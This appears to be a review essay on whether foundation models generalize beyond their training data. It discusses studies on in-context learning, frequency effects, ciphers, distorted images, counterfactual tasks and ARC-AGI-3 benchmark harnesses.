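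In one experiment, half of the training functions were linear with 20 non-zero coefficients, and half were linear with only two. Given 16 examples of a new function, the model did about as well as a specialist model trained only on that function's family. The specialists did poorly on each other's family. So the mixed model could identify which family a function came from and use a suitable method.

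A model trained on straight lines and cosine waves handled each well, but its predictions became erratic on weighted averages of the two, such as 0.5 · 2x + 0.5 · cos(2πx). Its predictions were reasonable only when the line or the wave dominated. A weighted average of two training functions is inside the convex hull of the training functions by definition, so being inside the hull didn't help here either. The model also failed to recombine functions it had learned, although no training sequence had shown two functions added together.

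Distance from the training data predicted performance better when Yadlowsky and colleagues varied the frequency of the waves. The average frequency in training was 1, and values below 0.01 or above 5 occurred at most about 100 times in a billion sequences. The model handled fairly uncommon frequencies but failed on the extremely rare ones.

Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data cover than on any general ability to extrapolate. They are cautious about applying this to language. They tried to train a version of their model that read numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but it barely learned. It is also unclear what a weighted average of two language tasks would be.

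### Task diversity and copying

Coverage can mean having examples of every task, or having enough different tasks for a model to learn a rule that applies to all of them. Yadlowsky and colleagues cite Raventós and colleagues (2023), who studied linear regression and argued that a transformer must be pretrained on sufficiently diverse functions before it can learn new ones in context.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found a similar effect in a copying task and worked out how the network solved it. Each sequence had 64 random tokens, with one segment of 10 to 19 tokens appearing twice. The model had to predict the second copy one token at a time. In training, some tokens were much more common than others. The out-of-distribution test drew all tokens with equal frequency and used repeated segments of 25 tokens.

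A transformer with two attention layers first learned to guess common tokens, which helped only on data like its training set. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors fell abruptly on both that data and data unlike its training set. A transformer with one layer learned only to guess common tokens.

Suppose the sequence contains A, B, C and later A, B. The first of the two layers records, at each position, the token that came before, so the position holding C records a B. When the model reaches the second B, the second layer finds the position that records a B and predicts the token there, C. Researchers call the component that does this search an induction head. Neither step depends on which tokens are involved or how long the segment is, so the rule carries over to new tokens and lengths.

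The model learned this rule only when the training data were varied enough. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the model failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools, it memorized the segments instead.

This is length generalization, but an easy case of it. Song and colleagues note that longer repeated segments give the model a stronger signal. The whole sequence also apparently still had 64 tokens, so the model didn't have to deal with unfamiliar positions, as it would when adding longer numbers.

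### Chains of reasoning steps

In their "mirage" study, Zhao and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models from scratch to transform short strings of letters with two operations. One, f₁, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other, f₂, moves the first letter to the end. Each problem named two operations, and the model had to write the string after each.

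The models solved 100% of problems that used combinations from training. The table shows their results on new combinations, where f₁f₂ means f₁ followed by f₂.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct intermediate steps (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁f₁, f₁f₂, f₂f₁ | f₂f₂ | 100 | 0.01 |
| f₁f₂, f₂f₁, f₂f₂ | f₁f₁ | 100 | 0.01 |
| f₁f₂ | f₂f₁ | 0 | 100 |
| f₂f₁ | f₁f₂ | 0 | 100 |

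In the last two rows, the model carried out the operations in the order it had learned. It got the right answer because the order does not affect the result. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the written steps reflect patterns in the training data rather than logical inference.

In the first row, applying f₂ twice to LAMP should give AMPL and then MPLA. The model got the first step right and the second wrong. In training, whenever f₂ came first, f₁ came second. A model that always applied f₁ after f₂, whatever the second instruction was, would have made no mistakes in training, and it would turn AMPL into NZCY. This shortcut fits the training data as well as the intended rule does, just as photographs of tortoises on land fit both a rule based on the shell and one based on the background.

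The result shows that a transformer may not prefer the rule a person would infer. But three combinations of two operations are very little to learn from, so it doesn't show that transformers can't learn to combine operations. The models also quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. This resembles the chess models that learned a withheld rule faster because they already knew related ones.

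The models also failed to generalize to new lengths. Those trained only on four-letter strings produced no exact matches on strings of three or five letters, because they added or dropped letters to make the output four letters long. Those trained only on one-step problems could not solve two-step ones. Here too, the training data contained a single length, while Song and colleagues' copying model was trained on ten.

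Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the expected loss in the test:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B · TV + a term for sampling error

R_train is the average loss on the training data, B is the largest possible loss, and TV measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the test contains only combinations absent from training, TV is 1 and the bound allows a loss of 2B, twice the maximum, so it does not predict the failures the experiments found.

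### From small models to large ones

These experiments all used small models trained on artificial data, so they may be weak evidence about large models trained on web text, which contains a huge variety of tasks and many examples of people combining them. The results on diversity strengthen this objection, since a model can fail when trained on a few hundred patterns but succeed when trained on a thousand.

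Zhao and colleagues varied the size of their models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and the results looked similar throughout. They saw the same trends when they fine-tuned two pretrained language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter problems. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems can teach a pretrained model the same shortcuts, so these tests are better evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about what broad pretraining provides.

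Song and colleagues disabled the 50 attention heads that behaved most like induction heads in each of eight existing language models pretrained on ordinary text. They compared this with disabling 50 random heads. One task was to sort words into sports, plants and animals using examples in the prompt. Disabling the induction heads hurt performance only a little when the prompt used those category names, but much more when arbitrary symbols replaced them. The models had probably never seen prompts like these symbol-labeled ones.

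They also tested mathematics, using 12 school-level questions rewritten with random numbers and with symbols as names. Llama 2 70B got 87% right. Disabling 250 induction heads reduced this to 10%, while disabling 250 random heads reduced it only to 76%.

This is good evidence that large models rely on the same general copying rule that the two-layer transformer learned. It is weaker evidence about whether they can reason in new ways, because the rewritten questions kept the structure of the originals. The models also needed their induction heads for the original mathematics questions, so these heads are not specific to unfamiliar data.

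### What the definitions predict

The claim that foundation models "only interpolate" is unclear until someone specifies the space. The convex-hull definition is exact but has little predictive value. With distance in learned features, researchers can test whether accuracy falls as inputs get further from the training data, provided that they fix the features before the test. They can also test predictions about recombination if they first specify the parts, how they combine, and the evidence that the model has learned both.

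Researchers could use sketches of dogs to test whether a model relies on distance from its training images or has learned object and style separately. They would train it on photographs of many animals, including dogs, and on sketches of cats and a few other animals, but not dogs. If the model's features group images mainly by style, the training image nearest to a sketched dog may be a sketched cat, and a model that relies on distance would answer "cat". A model that has learned object and style separately would answer "dog". Its accuracy on sketched dogs should also improve as the training data include more of the other animals in both styles, even without any sketched dogs.

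If the model answered "dog", one person might call it extrapolation to a new kind of image and another might call it interpolation between known objects and styles. They would expect the same behaviour from the model, so they disagree only about words. The factual questions are how many combinations of object and style a model has to see before it can handle the others, and whether broad pretraining reduces that number.

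## How performance follows what the training text contains

Counts of training examples don't depend on the model under test, whereas distances in a network's own features do. Researchers can search a public training set for examples relevant to a test question, count them, and see how accuracy changes with the count. If coverage explains a model's successes, accuracy should fall as relevant examples become rarer, but it should fall much less if the model has learned rules that apply to new cases, at least on tasks that a rule can solve.

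### Concepts in image collections

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from the category names and captions of 27 test sets, and counted how often each appears in five collections of captioned images. They did this in three steps:

1. They searched the captions for the concept's words, after reducing each word to its dictionary form. A caption matched a concept of several words only if it contained all of them.
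2. They ran an image-tagging model over the pictures and counted a picture only if the tagger was at least 70% confident that it showed the concept.
3. They kept the image-caption pairs that passed both searches.

The third step matters because many captions don't describe their pictures. In YFCC-15M, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs, compared with 5% in LAION-400M.

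Across ten CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same number of points each time its count n grew tenfold:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

The table shows average accuracy (%) for one network design, ViT-B/16, trained on four of the collections. The number in each collection's name is roughly its size in millions of pairs.

| Training set | n = 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
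|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

Concepts with 100–1,000 matching pairs in LAION-400M average 61.3% accuracy, and those with 1,000–10,000 average 70.7%. A concept with 300 pairs would need 2,700 more for a tenfold increase, which would put it in the range where accuracy averages about 9 points higher. The next tenfold increase would take another 27,000. Over the three tenfold steps from 1–10 pairs to 1,000–10,000, accuracy rises by an average of 6.2 points per step. If that trend continued, raising accuracy from 71% to about 89% would take three more steps, bringing the concept to 3 million pairs, and about 130 concepts of that size would fill the whole collection.

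This calculation assumes that adding images of a concept would have the effect the table suggests, but the table compares different concepts. Things people photograph often may also be easier to recognise. Many of the rare concepts are bird species and aircraft models, such as Cassin's finch and the A310 airliner, which look a lot like other birds and aircraft and would be hard to identify however often they appeared in the training data.

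Udandarao and colleagues took a 200-million-image version of LAION and removed the 50 million images most similar to test images. The trend remained, so near-copies of test items don't explain it. It also remained for a model trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs, whose mix of concepts was deliberately different from the web's. That is some evidence against the worry about difficulty, because the concepts common in the artificial set need not be the ones common online. A more direct test would change the number of images of one concept and keep everything else the same.

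The paper reports significantly lower accuracy for concepts with no matches in the training data (the n = 0 column) than for other concepts. This is true of the three smaller collections but not of LAION-400M, where the model scored 51.8% on concepts with no matches and 52.1% on those with one to ten. Either CLIP can recognise things it has no examples of, or the search missed the examples. The search probably missed many, because the team set the tagger's threshold high to avoid false matches and accepted that it would overlook some true ones. They left zero-count concepts out of their main results for this reason, although concepts that truly had no examples should be the most informative.

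They also built a test set, "Let It Wag!", with 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on Let It Wag!. The best model they tested, a larger network trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 83.4% and 71.9%, which reduced the gap from 30 points to 12. Rare concepts are therefore a weakness of CLIP models, but one that can be reduced. The test set also doesn't separate rarity from difficulty, because it includes many finches, which are hard to tell apart.

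### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same kind of counting for text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase.

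The counts are rough. The team read a sample of 300 matched documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. But counts of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well, and neither predicted it at all where the two names rarely appeared together.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the team looked at people who answered a second set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

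A retraining experiment gives more direct evidence. The team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, and then trained another after deleting every document that matched a sample of trivia questions. This removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that had many matching documents in the full dataset. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, and accuracy on rare facts was already too low to drop much. Even so, the drop in accuracy on common facts is hard to explain unless the first model had learned them from the deleted documents.

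The deletion is also relevant to reworded copies of test items, which the usual contamination checks miss. GPT-3's developers looked for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. "Dante was born in Florence" shares no such run with the trivia question but still gives away the answer. A search for the two names finds that sentence however it is worded. For factual questions, the contamination that matters may therefore be the fact appearing in ordinary text in many different wordings, which removing exact copies of the test does little to reduce.

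Like the medical exams, these questions require facts that a model can't work out, so the results are only weak evidence against general robustness. Tasks whose answers follow from a rule are a better test of robustness.

### Common and uncommon numbers

Multiplication is one such task. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public collection of text on which the model was trained. Their measure is the performance gap:

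Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should have almost no gap in accuracy between the most and least common numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of products right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. Its accuracy must therefore have been at least 77.6% for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

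The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model got every conversion right. When converting years to months, which requires multiplying by 12, it scored 56.7%, with a gap of 58.7 points.

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. One reason for caution is that the most common numbers probably include many small or round ones, such as 2 and 10, which are easier to multiply. Even the rare numbers in the study appear millions of times in the Pile, but it may contain too few examples of multiplying them.

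### Ciphers and other rare tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, controlled for difficulty by comparing common and rare versions of the same task. Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Efmk tqdq!". A person who can decode one can decode the other. But the shift of 13, which people on web forums use to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, is over 100 times more common in web text than the shift of 12.

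GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in C4. For every other shift, its accuracy was below 3%. With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, so a model can learn both from examples of either, but that advantage can't explain the success with 1 and 3.

The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks. All five models the team tested were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in web text. GPT-4 did well on the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and poorly on (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use.

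The likelihood of the correct answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages in the shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the fit alone should settle the answer. If the model estimates the fit imprecisely, however, several messages seem possible, and the model favours the one that is most likely as ordinary text. In one case, the correct answer said that names were "chanted" for security reasons, but GPT-4 wrote "changed".

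These scores come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy on the ciphers substantially, and a model that can write and run a program should be able to solve them easily. Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, so current accuracy is probably much higher. But both frequency effects remained when GPT-4 worked step by step, so higher accuracy alone wouldn't show that the effects had disappeared.

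OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the team used C4 and the Pile as stand-ins. This is reasonable because web collections resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the document counts in five text collections, where 1 would mean the same order. But if the same facts are rare in every collection, we can't tell by comparing existing collections whether a model fails on those facts because they are rare or because of something else about them.

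### Word overlap with benchmarks

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, chose four text collections that differ more, and trained their own models, with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, on samples of each. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks. To measure how closely a collection matches a benchmark, they used the cross-entropy of the benchmark's words:

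H = −Σ P_bench(w) · log P_train(w)

P_bench(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P_train(w) is the same share for the training text. H is low when words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the training text. Whether the training text contains the benchmark's words at all does not explain the differences in performance, since each collection contained about 99.9% of them.

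For most benchmarks, the collection with the lowest cross-entropy produced the best model, but the last row of the table is an exception. The table gives cross-entropy and then the score (%) for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 11.19, 65.9 | 11.55, 63.2 | 11.65, 54.6 |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 11.20, 40.2 | 11.06, 40.8 | 11.04, 41.3 |
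| MMLU (exam questions) | 11.36, 25.9 | 11.41, 25.0 | 11.52, 23.4 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 12.87, 80.9 | 12.42, 61.0 | 12.66, 80.5 |

The HellaSwag row is the most persuasive evidence for the paper's claim. C4 matches this benchmark most closely and gives the best score, though only by about a point, even though developers usually consider FineWeb-Edu and DCLM better datasets. The MMLU row is weak evidence because its questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

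Three collections can be ranked in only six ways, so a match between the rankings by word overlap and by score on any one benchmark could easily be luck. For the largest models, the rankings matched on all eight benchmarks plotted, which luck explains poorly, even though several of the benchmarks cover similar subjects. But the collections also differ in topic, style and quality, so word overlap may predict the score without causing it. For example, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, has more school science vocabulary because it has more text about school science.

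Chung and Kim conclude that many benchmarks are only weakly out of distribution. Their measure ignores word order, so it can't support that conclusion. In the PAWS pairs, for example, swapping two words changes a question's meaning but not its word counts. A benchmark can share its vocabulary with the training text and still test a skill the text never demonstrates. The result does show that the training text covers the subject matter of these benchmarks, which makes them weak evidence of robustness to new subjects.

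Word overlap also failed to predict performance on grammar, where the collection with the closest match gave by far the worst score. It didn't predict accuracy across languages either, but that may be a fault in the measurement, which splits text into words at spaces. Chinese, one of the languages tested, doesn't put spaces between words.

### Stored answers and general procedures

The cipher results show that GPT-4 doesn't only retrieve stored answers, despite the strong frequency effects. It decoded many sentences that it had almost certainly never seen encoded, so it must have learned a procedure for the shift of 13. That procedure didn't extend to a shift of 12. A model can therefore learn a procedure that works on new inputs but only for one narrow version of a task, and whether the procedure counts as general depends on whether the test changes the input or the task.

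McCoy and colleagues found that unusual inputs affected performance much less than unusual tasks did. On most tasks where they varied the likelihood of the input text, it had little or no effect. The clear exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model must have read to know. One of the five models, Claude 3, did best on a cipher shift of 13 but also decoded some of the rare shifts well. This suggests that it had learned a broader procedure than the others.

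An experiment on rare facts gives even clearer evidence of a general procedure. When Kandpal and colleagues put a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer into the prompt, GPT-Neo models no longer struggled with rare facts. Their accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest matching training documents, as it had been for people. How often a fact appeared in the training data mattered much more for recalling it than for finding it in a paragraph. Finding it is a modest skill, and the copying rule that Song and colleagues traced in larger models may explain much of it, but it worked on names that were rare in the training data.

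### What a log-linear trend implies

If web data have only moved the boundary of the training distribution, the trend means that this boundary is gradual. CLIP needs more than a few examples to recognise a concept reliably, and it is still improving between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The trend also means that covering rare concepts takes a lot of data. The same concepts are rare in every collection, so collecting more web data adds mostly common ones, and the model may remain poor at unusual inputs even as its average score rises.

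Models unsurprisingly do better on facts and bird names that are more common in the training text. If pretraining makes models generally robust, however, the same pattern needs explaining on tasks where one rule covers every case, such as ciphers. On ciphers, it suggests that GPT-4 hadn't learned the rule a person would use.

But the trend has a starting level, a, as well as a slope, b, and the starting level is evidence for general robustness. In the table of CLIP results, concepts with 1 to 10 matching pairs had 12% accuracy after training on CC-3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M, with the same network design. Since the number of matching pairs is similar, most of the 40-point difference must come from something else, presumably the other images and the longer training. Within a single collection, accuracy was 19 to 31 points higher for concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs than for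 those with 1 to 10.

This comparison is imperfect because the two ranges contain different concepts and the search may have missed more examples in the larger collection. On the coverage view, close relatives among the other images, such as other finches, could also count as partial coverage. Still, the result agrees with the retraining experiments, in which models that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings.

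The formula can't predict accuracy on a concept that is absent from the training data. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and as n approaches zero the predicted accuracy falls without limit, which is impossible. A trend fitted to concepts that appear there can be used to estimate how much each extra example improves accuracy, but not how well a model will do without any.

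## Tests built to be unlike the training data

Researchers can test how well a model does without relevant training examples by giving it inputs that the web is unlikely to contain. They don't need to search or filter the training data, so the method also works on models whose developers keep their data private. But they have to show that the inputs are new to the model and not just difficult. If a model can't recognise a dog behind a dense pattern of shapes, the pattern may be unfamiliar, or it may hide too much of the dog.

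### Artificial distortions

ImageNet-C was once unlike the training data, because its blur, noise and similar corruptions were new to models trained only on clean photographs. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and easily found similar images. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on images with the same kinds of corruption.

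They designed six distortions that they expected to be very rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small tiles, each of which is another picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts segments of the image, alters their colours and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as bent vertical strokes in the original colours.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
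- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard divides the image into a grid and makes neighbouring squares lighter or darker.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, producing 131,040 test images. They set the top strength of each distortion at the point where either people or a standard network, ViT-B, could do no better than guess. A model has to choose between 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and dog, so guessing scores about 6%.

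To check that the images were unusual, they measured the distance between collections in the features of a CLIP model. The measure, called FID, is:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary within each. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Part of each distance must come from the ImageNet photographs, whose subjects differ from those in LAION. FID also compares whole collections, so LAION could still contain thousands of images similar to LAION-C's. Photomosaics and glitch art are established kinds of picture, and Udandarao and colleagues' counts suggest that a few thousand examples can make a real difference to CLIP.

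Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the images. They compared the models with 19 students, who made 11,400 classifications in a darkened laboratory. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category.

The best models were far more accurate than the best person on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. They were about as accurate as the best person on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted images.

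The students might have done better with more time. Many of the models also had an advantage. Their developers had fine-tuned them on ImageNet's training photographs, which come from the same source as the test photographs, so only the distortion was new to those models.

The models also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong (c_obs) with how often this would happen by chance (c_exp):

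κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Li and colleagues found that κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. Two observers who are each right on 80% of images would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance, and on 80.8% if κ were 0.4. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels, such as the water around a boat hidden under stickers. So a model could be robust to a new distortion and still depend on a shortcut.

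Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified. They took a large CLIP network that had been pretrained on two billion web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it again on 336,000 training photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 35.4 |
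| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 27.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 9.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 42.8 |

The network averaged 57% before this training and 88% after it. If coverage alone explained robustness and the distortions were absent from the web, the first figure should have been close to 6%. If broad pretraining had made the network fully robust, the extra training should have added little. The exact sizes of the two effects don't mean much, because Li and colleagues chose how strong to make the distortions. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the 57% came from web pretraining, because it didn't include a matching network trained on ImageNet alone.

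### Difficulty as a sign of novelty

Li and colleagues also use the models' low scores as evidence that LAION-C is out of distribution. They argue that if models solve one test almost perfectly and do much worse on another, the second is probably further from the training data. The reasoning becomes circular if we then use the same scores to show that models aren't robust. Any test that models passed would count as in distribution, so no test result could count as evidence of general robustness.

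LAION-C avoids the worst of this problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score could mean either good generalization or a familiar test, and they use the feature distance as separate evidence of unfamiliarity. But they chose distortions partly for their difficulty, after early trials showed that models coped well with simpler ones. Some of the rejected distortions may have been just as unfamiliar, so LAION-C probably underestimates how well models handle new distortions in general. This makes the models' results against people more impressive.

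The fine-tuning results are a better guide to the effect of unfamiliarity than difficulty alone. After training on Stickers, the network still misclassified about a third of the images, probably because the stickers hid too much. The 42.8 points it gained are closer to the accuracy it had lost to unfamiliarity. A small gain is still ambiguous. The network may have handled the checkerboard well because it had seen similar lighting on the web, or because it could cope with lighting it had never seen.

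The circularity is worse in a newer test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, treat an object as out of distribution if it is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such objects, they use several models trained in the same way as CLIP to score how well an object's name fits an image. With ideal training, this score would rise and fall with the pointwise mutual information between an image x and a description c:

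PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c))]

Suppose 1% of all captions mention a cup, but 20% of captions for images like a given one do. The ratio is 20 and the PMI is about 3. A caption for a kitchen photograph with a cup half-hidden at the edge may be no more likely than usual to mention the cup, so the PMI would be about 0.

The benchmark has a hard part, with about 18,000 yes-or-no items on objects that all the scoring models flagged, and an easier part, with about 22,000 items on objects that only some of them flagged. People check the selection. Lin and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which did notably worse on these objects than on ordinary ones, even though the objects belong to common categories.

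This is a real weakness, and it could be dangerous in a car that has to notice a pedestrian at the edge of the picture. But photographs with a cup at the edge are common on the web, and the training data instead lack captions that mention the cup. Lin and colleagues reply that their images have negligible overlap in meaning with the training data of open models, but they also report that the benchmark's out-of-distribution items are statistically equivalent to a corresponding subset of that data, which suggests that the training data contained similar cases. The main finding may be that CLIP-style models and newer vision-language models have trouble with the same objects.

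### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can choose new tasks for language models without looking at the models' scores. They take a familiar task and change one of its rules, while trying to keep it equally hard. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced a set of these counterfactual tasks, including adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base.

In base 10, 14 + 27 is 41. In base 9 it is 42, because each place is worth nine times the one to its right. The units add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Anyone who understands carrying can do this sum, but a model that has memorised base-10 answers will write 41.

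*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) formalizes the idea by defining a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under assumptions w about the world. The counterfactual test changes the default assumptions used in the ordinary test, so the same x has a different correct answer. A model that has learned how the answer depends on w should handle both tests.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* tested addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. These are close enough to base 10 to limit differences in difficulty, and they allow a comparison between common and uncommon bases, since programmers often use 8 and 16 but hardly ever 9 or 11. The paper also tested whether a model understood each base by asking which number comes next, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. A model that gets this right but the sum wrong probably hasn't just misunderstood the question.

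They tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. According to the survey, the models had some abstract ability to solve such tasks but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer easily. This agrees with the cipher results, in which GPT-4 could decode new messages with a shift of 13 but not with a shift of 12. It is also consistent with Llama 2 70B's high score on Song and colleagues' rewritten mathematics questions, because new numbers, unlike a new number base, don't change the procedure.

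All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the test has become harder to interpret since then. A developer can generate millions of base-9 sums and train a model on them. A perfect score from a current model would then be weak evidence that it can adapt to changed rules, even if nobody had copied any test questions.

### Games without instructions

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation has tried to stay ahead of this problem with a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the player sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and has to work out the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, concludes that the reasoning of leading models is still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage" and links this to new forms of benchmark contamination. A model can practise on many puzzles of the same kind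 without seeing any from the test, which is equivalent to domain contamination.

The same report describes networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining that were competitive on these puzzles, so a good score doesn't require broad pretraining.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive games instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for and plan its moves. The games rely on what the foundation calls core knowledge and avoid facts that a model could look up. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135 of them.

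The score for each level depends on the number of actions. If a is the model's number and h is that of the second-best of ten first-time human players, the score for a completed level is:

score = min(1, (h / a)²)

If the human needs 10 actions for a level and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. A model that solves every level with twice as many actions as the human would therefore score 25% overall, so that score doesn't mean that a model solved a quarter of the games. The total also gives more weight to later levels.

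The table shows how quickly the best scores rose. The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other months after March come from *Results*, a running list of scores. ARC Prize published both.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16 |
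| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Unspecified | 97.46 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Unspecified | 97.72 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Unspecified | 100.00 |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model decides to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories so they still fit. GPT-6's score on the running list, 99.95%, is close to its adapter score and far from its standard one. The other near-perfect scores may therefore also depend on harnesses of this kind.

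GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both September tests, so what it learned in training can't explain the 37-point gap. In the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The model could evidently handle the games but did much worse when it lost track of its earlier work.

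The same may be true of some earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because, by the company's account, the model had already solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history roughly tripled the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts settings like these if they are available to every user and weren't developed for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

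In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-designed harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill on the known game must have come from the people who wrote the harness.

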